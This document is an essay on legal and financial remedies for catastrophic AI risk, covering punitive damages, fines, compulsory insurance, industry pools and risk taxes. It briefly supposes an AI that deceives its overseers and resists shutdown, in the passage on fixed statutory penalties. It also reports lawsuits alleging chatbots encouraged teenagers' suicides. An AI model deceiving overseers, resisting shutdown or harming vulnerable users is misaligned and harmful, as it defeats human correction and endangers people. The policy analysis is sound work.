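Most of the private suits concern chatbots and their users' mental health. *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in 2024, was one of the first. Megan Garcia blamed Character.AI's chatbot for her 14-year-old son's suicide and asked for punitive damages. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the case, along with others, in January 2026 on undisclosed terms.

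*Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, still seems to be pending. Adam Raine's parents are seeking punitive damages on behalf of his estate, so California's felony-conviction rule does not apply. Their allegation about Altman would help them prove malice.

More cases are arriving. Bernard and Hendrix report that Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organization that brings such suits, and its co-counsel filed four more complaints against OpenAI in October, having already filed a dozen in California. Courts are handling many of the earlier ones together. One of the new suits accuses the company of negligence over the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). Stan (2026) noted in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that by June, courts had also rejected chatbot companies' attempts to rely on Section 230, the federal law that shields websites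 from suits over what their users post.

These suits show that victims of AI systems can find lawyers and survive early motions, but they offer less support for the near-miss proposal. Preventing a chatbot from encouraging a teenager's suicide may have little effect on the chance that a different system kills a million people. The plaintiffs don't need to argue about extinction, and their lawyers would probably consider it a distraction from the child's death.

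Confidential settlements also weaken Weil's argument about expectations, because other developers cannot see the amounts paid. If the strongest cases all settle this way, developers will have few verdicts from which to learn what a near miss costs, and Weil's proposal relies on them knowing roughly how much.

State attorneys general are less likely to settle in secret. Those of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in October, and Florida's had sued in June. They mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were not, especially for children. Consumer protection laws usually let attorneys general seek fines and court orders, but not punitive damages. On September 28, Florida asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further. Such an order would harm the company far more than punitive damages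 under Florida's cap of three times compensation.

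## Which changes in the law would close the gap?

Under current law, punitive damages make developers pay for very little of the risk of catastrophe. Courts tie the award to the plaintiffs' compensation, a developer cannot pay more than it owns, and nobody can sue until a system has hurt someone. To close the gap, a remedy would have to be free of the constitutional limit on the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, cover harm that exceeds a developer's assets, and apply even if no near miss has occurred. Legislatures could rewrite the rules on punitive damages, fine developers, charge them before anything goes wrong, or regulate their conduct directly.

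### Announcing the awards in advance

Weil would like a legislature to adopt his proposal because lawsuits may take too long to change what developers expect. A statute would give developers notice, but the constitutional limit on the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would still apply.

Dropping the recklessness requirement, as Weil proposes, could even lower the limit, because judges allow less punishment for less blameworthy conduct. In the earlier high case, a jury that found the developer liable had a 50% chance of also finding it reckless, and the expected payout was $280 million. Suppose the statute made punitive damages automatic, and judges allowed a 9:1 ratio for reckless developers but only 1:1 for others. The average punitive award after judicial review would be $500 million, and the expected payout would rise only to about $310 million.

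The change would matter more in the low case, where the ratio was already 1:1 and the chance of a recklessness finding was 10%. The payout there would rise tenfold, but only from $1.1 million to $11 million.

### Sharing the award with the state

Weil's formula would also give some plaintiffs far more than they lost. In the running example, someone who lost $1 million would receive $810 million. Several states already take part of each punitive award for public purposes, an arrangement called split recovery. Under Oregon Revised Statutes 31.735, the plaintiff keeps 30%, the state's fund for crime victims gets 60%, and a fund for court buildings and security gets 10%. If a state adopted the same split but put its 70% into a fund for AI safety research, the plaintiff would keep $243 million and the fund would get $567 million.

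Oregon does enforce its claim. In 2011 its supreme court ruled that Philip Morris owed the state 60% of Mayola Williams's $79.5 million award, or about $48 million before interest.

Split recovery makes large awards easier to defend politically, but it doesn't make them larger, because judges compare the whole award with the compensation, whoever receives the money. Split recovery may also reduce what developers pay in settlements. Suppose both sides expect $900 million in punitive damages to survive appeal. Without a split, the plaintiffs would have little reason to settle for much less. Under Oregon's split they would keep only 30%, or $270 million, after a trial, so any settlement above that amount would leave them better off. If the two sides settled at the midpoint, the developer would pay $585 million and the state would get nothing. Plaintiffs with small claims might not sue at all.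 Someone who lost $10,000 and won nine times that amount in punitive damages would keep $27,000 of the $90,000, which might not cover her lawyer's fees.

### Why fines follow a different rule

A state could instead fine the developer and keep all the money. The Eighth Amendment's Excessive Fines Clause would then apply, and it works differently from the limit on punitive damages.

In *Browning-Ferris Industries v. Kelco Disposal* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that the Excessive Fines Clause does not cover punitive damages in a private lawsuit. A national waste company had cut its prices to drive a former manager's new business out of Burlington, Vermont. The jury awarded the new business $51,000 in compensation and about $6 million in punitive damages, which the waste company called an excessive fine. The Court reasoned that the clause descends from English limits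 on the Crown, which had used fines to raise money and ruin its opponents. The clause is therefore meant to restrain the government, which had no part in this lawsuit.

That reasoning complicates split recovery. According to LexPlug's *Browning-Ferris Industries v. Kelco Disposal, Inc*, private awards are exempt from the Excessive Fines Clause when the government is not a party and receives no share of the damages. Oregon's 70% share might therefore count as a fine. A state that copied Oregon could face that limit in addition to the ratio.

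In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a fine is unconstitutional if it is grossly disproportional to the gravity of the offense. Hosep Bajakajian had tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without reporting it. The money was lawful, and he was taking it abroad to repay a debt. The government wanted to keep all of it, which the Court ruled would be grossly disproportional. The maximum fine under the federal sentencing guidelines was $5,000. In *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019), the Court unanimously held that the Excessive Fines Clause also binds the states. Indiana had seized a $42,000 Land Rover from a man who sold a small amount of heroin, although the maximum fine for his crime was $10,000.

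Under this test, a court compares the fine with the offense rather than with a plaintiff's loss. The fine doesn't require a plaintiff, just as a driver can owe a speeding fine without hitting anyone. A state could therefore fine a developer for a dangerous release before the system hurt anyone, and the ratio would not apply.

The fine would still have to be proportionate to the offense. Bajakajian's offense was failing to report, which is also what most AI safety laws now punish. A court might well strike down a billion-dollar fine for a late incident report. A legislature that wanted fines of that size would do better to impose them for exposing people to a serious risk.

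### Sums that a statute fixes

Courts are also more lenient when a private plaintiff collects an amount the legislature chose. According to Quimbee's *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway Co. v. Williams*, a railway charged 66 cents more for a fare than Arkansas allowed. State law let passengers sue for a penalty of $50 to $300, and the trial court set it at $75, about 114 times the overcharge.

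The U.S. Supreme Court (1919) upheld the penalty, reasoning that a legislature may base the amount on the wrong to the public even if the money goes to the passenger. Such a penalty violates due process only if it is "so severe and oppressive as to be wholly disproportioned to the offense" and obviously unreasonable. This is close to what Weil needs, because it lets a legislature do something similar to what the Court refused to let a jury do in the Philip Morris case, which was to punish a company for harm to the public.

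There are decent reasons for treating the two differently. The railway could read the range of penalties before it sold the ticket, so the unpredictability that bothered the justices in *Gore* was mostly absent. Elected legislators had also chosen that range, and it applied to every railway in the state.

Recent courts have applied the 1919 test to much larger sums. In 2012 a federal appeals court approved $222,000 in statutory damages against a woman who had shared 24 songs online, and it declined to use the punitive damages guideposts. But in an opinion on the Arkansas Courts website, a court struck down a penalty as exorbitant, even though it accepted that penalties are generally a matter for the legislature. In 2022 another federal appeals court considered a judgment of $925 million, or $500 a call, against a company that had made 1.85 million illegal robocalls. It sent the case back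 for the trial judge to decide whether the total was unconstitutional, even if $500 a call was not.

Hanson's formula fits the railway case better than Weil's. A legislature could set fixed penalties based on facts about the accident, such as $2 billion if the AI deceived its overseers and $10 billion if it also resisted being shut down. In the running example, those penalties would be 20 and 100 times the compensation. If the statute instead required jurors to estimate the chance of extinction, the penalty would be as unpredictable as ordinary punitive damages, and a court would probably apply the usual ratio.

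A schedule seems the most promising way to get courts to uphold large awards, though nobody knows whether judges would extend a rule about $75 penalties to awards of $10 billion. It is also a crude deterrent, because the developer would owe the same amount whether the chance of extinction had been one in a million or one in a billion.

### The penalties that states have chosen

The AI laws that states have passed set much lower penalties. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, and New York's RAISE Act allows at most $3 million. OpenAI takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. New York would need to impose its maximum penalty 27,000 times to collect $81 billion.

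The penalties also target the wrong conduct if the aim is to charge developers for risk. Both laws mainly punish developers that fail to publish safety information, report incidents or follow their own safety plans. A developer that met all these requirements but still released a dangerous model would owe no penalty.

Legislators have considered larger sums. New York's legislature first voted for maximums of $10 million and $30 million. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for repeat violations. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million.

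Higher public penalties could also help private plaintiffs, because judges compare punitive awards with the civil penalties for similar misconduct. A $900 million award would look much less excessive beside a $1 billion fine than beside a $1 million one.

### Compulsory insurance

Developers could also pay for risk from the day they release a model, through insurance premiums. Weil would require liability insurance in amounts that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could not release the model unless it bought a policy or raised enough capital from investors to cover the risk. An insurer, which is usually more cautious than an AI company, would therefore have a say in whether to release the model. Weil wants the insurance to cover punitive damages too, so states that ban such coverage would have to change their rules.

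Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a system closer to the one for nuclear power. Frontier developers would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. Victims could sue only the developer, and the law would cap the developer's liability. Trout thinks that raising the cap far above about $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful.

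In his 2025 article on regulation by insurance, Trout proposes requiring a handful of frontier developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover each. The policies could not exclude biological weapons, failures of critical infrastructure or other common catastrophe scenarios, and a policy bought from a developer's own subsidiary would not count. Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse policies much larger than $500 million. He would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, and have the government threaten to make existing insurers provide the cover jointly if the developers didn't form one.

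Such a law would reverse the insurance market's move away from covering AI damage. Allen cites an April 2026 news report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies.

A policy limit caps an insurer's losses, just as limited assets cap a developer's. In the running example, a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people is an expected harm of $1 billion. But an insurer with a $2 billion limit would expect to pay only $200,000 for that risk, and one with a $200 billion limit would expect to pay $20 million. Neither insurer would save anything if a precaution cut the death toll from a million to 100,000.

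Actual premiums would be much higher, because insurers charge extra for risks they don't understand. Trout reports that insurers might ask for 6% to 10% of the limit even on policies of a few hundred million dollars. At 6%, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million. The premium makes a developer safer only if it falls when the developer takes more care.

### Would insurers make AI safer?

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, doubt that it would. Their evidence comes from insurance against cyberattacks. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to work out how to expand this market. The government hoped insurers would study their claims, learn which precautions worked, and give discounts to companies that adopted them.

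The market grew, but insurers never learned to do this well. Most set premiums according to a company's revenue and industry, and a company that improved its security often saved nothing. Insurers assessed security with long questionnaires, which might show that a company used encryption but not whether it had set it up properly. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised them, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

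Insurers also found they could reduce claims without reducing attacks. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, describe how insurers brought in lawyers early to keep information about an attack out of later lawsuits. Sometimes the lawyers did not want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, so the insurers lost the data they needed to learn from the attack. An AI insurer could easily do the same after a near miss.

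Trout replies that nuclear insurers do better. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. Studies also suggest that insurance has reduced some catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks. Even a premium that depends only on a company's size would discourage the company from expanding a dangerous business too quickly.

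Schwarcz and Wolff seem to be right about a broad mandate, under which many insurers would sell small policies to thousands of companies. Their evidence is weaker against Trout's narrow version, because an insurer with $2 billion at stake on each of six customers could afford to examine them closely. But AI inspectors would know much less about what makes a system safe than nuclear inspectors, who already knew a good deal about reactor safety, and Trout suggests borrowing engineers from the developers being inspected.

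Insurance also cannot replace liability. The Institute for Law & AI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025) criticize the suggestion that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs they impose on others. If a developer owes its victims nothing, its liability insurer owes them nothing either, and the premium should be close to zero.

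### The nuclear pool

Under the Price-Anderson Act, the operator of each nuclear plant buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every reactor operator in the country pays a share of the rest, up to a maximum charge per reactor. Together, these charges can now total closer to $15 billion than the roughly $13 billion Trout and colleagues give, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission raised the maximum to about $158 million per reactor in 2023. The industry owes nothing beyond that total. For ordinary power plants, the Act only commits Congress to deciding how to compensate victims for the remainder, although Trout and colleagues describe the government as covering it.

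The shared layer gives operators a reason to watch one another. An industry body inspects their plants and normally keeps its findings confidential. When one utility ignored the body's warnings, the body passed them to the utility's board and the federal regulator. The chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

At $10 million a life, the $15.5 billion in the two layers would cover 1,550 deaths. That might be enough for most nuclear accidents, but it is far too little for the AI catastrophes that worry Weil, who objects to any cap. Trout answers that bankruptcy caps liability anyway, so a legal cap well above a developer's assets, with insurance up to the cap, is an improvement. This is a good argument for the insurance but a weaker one for the cap, because the richest developers' assets will grow and may eventually exceed the cap, which would then shield some of those assets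 from liability.

Trout calls the nuclear system a successful precedent, but Weil points out that Congress paired it with regulations that almost entirely stopped the industry from growing.

### Making competitors pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) proposes extending the pool without a fixed cap. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all of the damage, the others would have to pay the rest. Each firm's share would depend on how risky its business was, which a formula might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. States already use a similar arrangement when an insurance company fails.

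Suppose a developer with $50 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing $200 billion of harm. Its competitors would owe the other $150 billion, and one with a 30% share would owe $45 billion. That competitor's expected loss is $45 million, so getting the developer to halve the risk would save it $22.5 million, compared with nothing under current law. Friedman hopes competitors would respond by auditing one another, sharing safety tools and agreeing on minimum standards. Congress could exempt these agreements from antitrust law.

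A developer may become careless if its competitors will pay for its mistakes. Friedman's simplest solution is to make the developer lose everything it owns before its competitors pay anything, which would leave it no better off than under ordinary bankruptcy. He worries that this could destroy a company on the verge of a safety breakthrough. He considers lower thresholds, but each would bring back some of the carelessness.

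A harder problem is that competitors may be unable to control the risk they are paying for. A careful developer has no right to inspect a careless developer's models, and the careless developer has commercial reasons to refuse an inspection. The careful developer could lose billions of dollars because of a startup it has never dealt with.

The industry's money is also limited. Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic together have about $340 billion on hand, enough to pay for 34,000 deaths. Competitors pay only if a court first finds the original developer liable, so the plan depends on liability law working well, as Friedman acknowledges. The plan would do nothing about extinction, because no court could order anyone to pay afterward.

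### Government cover and a tax on risk

Trout's proposed fee on large training runs would pay for compulsory government coverage. The government would compensate victims of a catastrophe and charge developers according to the risk. If the fee equaled the full expected uninsurable harm in the running example, the developer would owe $81 billion before the system had hurt anyone. It could not avoid the fee by hiding near misses, and it could not train the model if it could not afford the fee.

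As Trout accepts, the government could not compensate anyone after human extinction, so for that risk the fee is really a tax. The constitutional ratio would not apply to such a fee or tax, because it does not punish anyone for injuring a plaintiff.

The fee is only as good as the estimate behind it, and Trout's method of calculating it also has a problem. He criticizes the fees the government charged nuclear plants because they depended on a plant's maximum power, which gave operators no reason to run it more carefully. Yet he recommends basing the AI fee on computing power, adjusted for more efficient algorithms. A careful developer and a careless one would then pay the same for equally large training runs. Trout allows for fees that experts set separately for each developer, which would fix the problem but require the experts to know much more about each company.

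He would spend part of the money on safety research. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil concedes that liability does not solve this problem well, because every developer benefits from research that one of them pays for. Under Trout's plan, developers would contribute to the projects they found useful, and the government would add money according to a formula called quadratic financing:

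total funding = (the sum of the square roots of the contributions)²

If one developer gives a project $4 million, the total is $4 million and the government adds nothing. If four developers give $1 million each, the total in millions is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = 16, so the government adds $12 million. The formula gives the most public money to research that many developers want. Developers could abuse it by agreeing to fund one another's projects, so Trout's proposal would need rules against collusion.

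Weil prefers liability to a tax because AI risk is harder to measure than pollution. The government can tax carbon dioxide by the ton because each ton does about the same damage whoever emits it, but it has no comparable unit for the danger of a new model.

But a tax does not have to cover the whole risk to improve on punitive damages. A tax of 1% of the expected harm would cost the developer in the running example $810 million, slightly less than the $900 million maximum award under a 9:1 limit. Halving the chance of extinction would save the developer $400 million in tax but nothing in punitive damages. However, the tax authority would have to recognize that the chance had halved. If it could measure only computing power, the developer would save nothing in tax either.

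### Liability or regulation?

Any of these charges might be too low, or a developer might misjudge the risk and release the model anyway. A regulator could instead forbid the release or require particular precautions. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, May 2024) argues for relying mainly on regulation and using liability to cover what regulation misses.

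They gave several reasons besides developers' inability to pay for the worst outcomes. If a criminal uses AI to steal a woman's bank password, she may never find out that AI was involved. Election interference may do serious damage without injuring anyone in a way that tort law recognizes. Cases can take years, and most settle before a judge makes new law. The developer that releases the most dangerous model may also be the one that most underestimates the danger, so the threat of liability would not deter it.

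Van der Merwe and colleagues still saw a role for lawsuits. Courts can adapt to new technology case by case, and an industry may find dozens of courts harder to influence than a single agency. A plaintiff can also cite a developer's violation of a safety rule as evidence of negligence, which gives developers another reason to follow the rule.

That August, Weil replied that liability should be the centerpiece. He argued that regulators are good at requiring established precautions but not at making companies look for new ones. A developer that expects to pay for the harm it causes will keep looking for better methods even after meeting every official requirement.

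His reply also identifies cases that liability cannot address. Suppose Meta publishes a model, Chinese companies learn from it, OpenAI hurries to stay ahead, and OpenAI's next system hurts someone. No court would hold Meta responsible for the injury. Developers may also be unable to defend themselves against hackers working for a foreign government, however much they would have to pay after a theft. Weil accepts that both problems may require regulation.

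Ramakrishnan has since changed his mind twice. In September 2024 he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that detailed regulation might be premature and that tort law was the best way to govern AI. By 2026 he had concluded that regulation was urgent, because dangerous capabilities were emerging while knowledge of AI safety remained poor. Weil's view has changed less. In a talk at Harvard Law School in February 2026, he still presented liability as the main tool, supported by compulsory insurance and punitive damages. In a 2026 report, Trout and colleagues, including Weil and Anderljung, note that scholars disagree about whether to expand or limit punitive damages for AI catastrophes.

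Ramakrishnan now also worries that liability could encourage what he calls gambling for resurrection. Suppose a developer has $50 billion and learns that it will probably owe $81 billion for a near miss. If it does nothing, its owners lose everything. If it rushes out a risky new model with a 10% chance of earning $60 billion, they have a 10% chance of keeping $29 billion. Any harm the model might do to others costs the owners nothing, because they lose everything in every other outcome anyway. Weil's proposed award could therefore make a developer more reckless during the years of appeals.

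Ramakrishnan also suggests that a developer could owe extra damages, to the victim or the government, if it failed to look for harmful incidents, disclose them or hire independent auditors. After a catastrophe, its directors and officers might have to pay personally if it had skipped a precaution that a comparable developer used. These rules would encourage developers to investigate risks, which ordinary liability discourages. Courts would be more likely to uphold them if the legislature fixed the extra amounts in advance, as in the railway case. But Ramakrishnan doubts that the rules would be enough without the outside checks on safety work that he wants the law to require.

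Requiring such checks would answer much of Weil's objection. A regulator can require thorough tests and let outsiders see the results without knowing how to build safe AI. The tests would also improve the estimates that insurers, tax authorities and juries need. But someone would still have to decide how much danger to accept, such as whether a 1-in-a-million chance of extinction was too high.

| Remedy | Does it escape the constitutional ratio? | Does it reach harm beyond the developer's assets? | Does it need a near miss first? |
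|---|---|---|---|
| Statute announcing jury-set awards without recklessness | No | Only by charging for the risk, up to what the developer owns | Yes |
| Split recovery | No | Only by charging for the risk, up to what the developer owns | Yes |
| Large penalty that a statute fixes | Probably | Only by charging for the risk, up to what the developer owns | No, if it applies to dangerous releases |
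| SB 53 and RAISE Act penalties | Yes | No, the maximums are too low | No |
| Compulsory insurance | Yes, for premiums and compensation | Yes, up to the policy limit | No |
| Nuclear-style pool | Yes, for compensation | Yes, up to the pool's limit | No |
| Shared residual liability | Yes, for compensation | Yes, up to what the industry owns | No |
| Government cover with a risk-based fee | Yes | Yes, if the fee reflects the full risk | No |
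| Tax on risk | Yes | Yes, if the tax reflects the full risk | No |
| Direct regulation | Yes | Yes, by preventing the harm | No |
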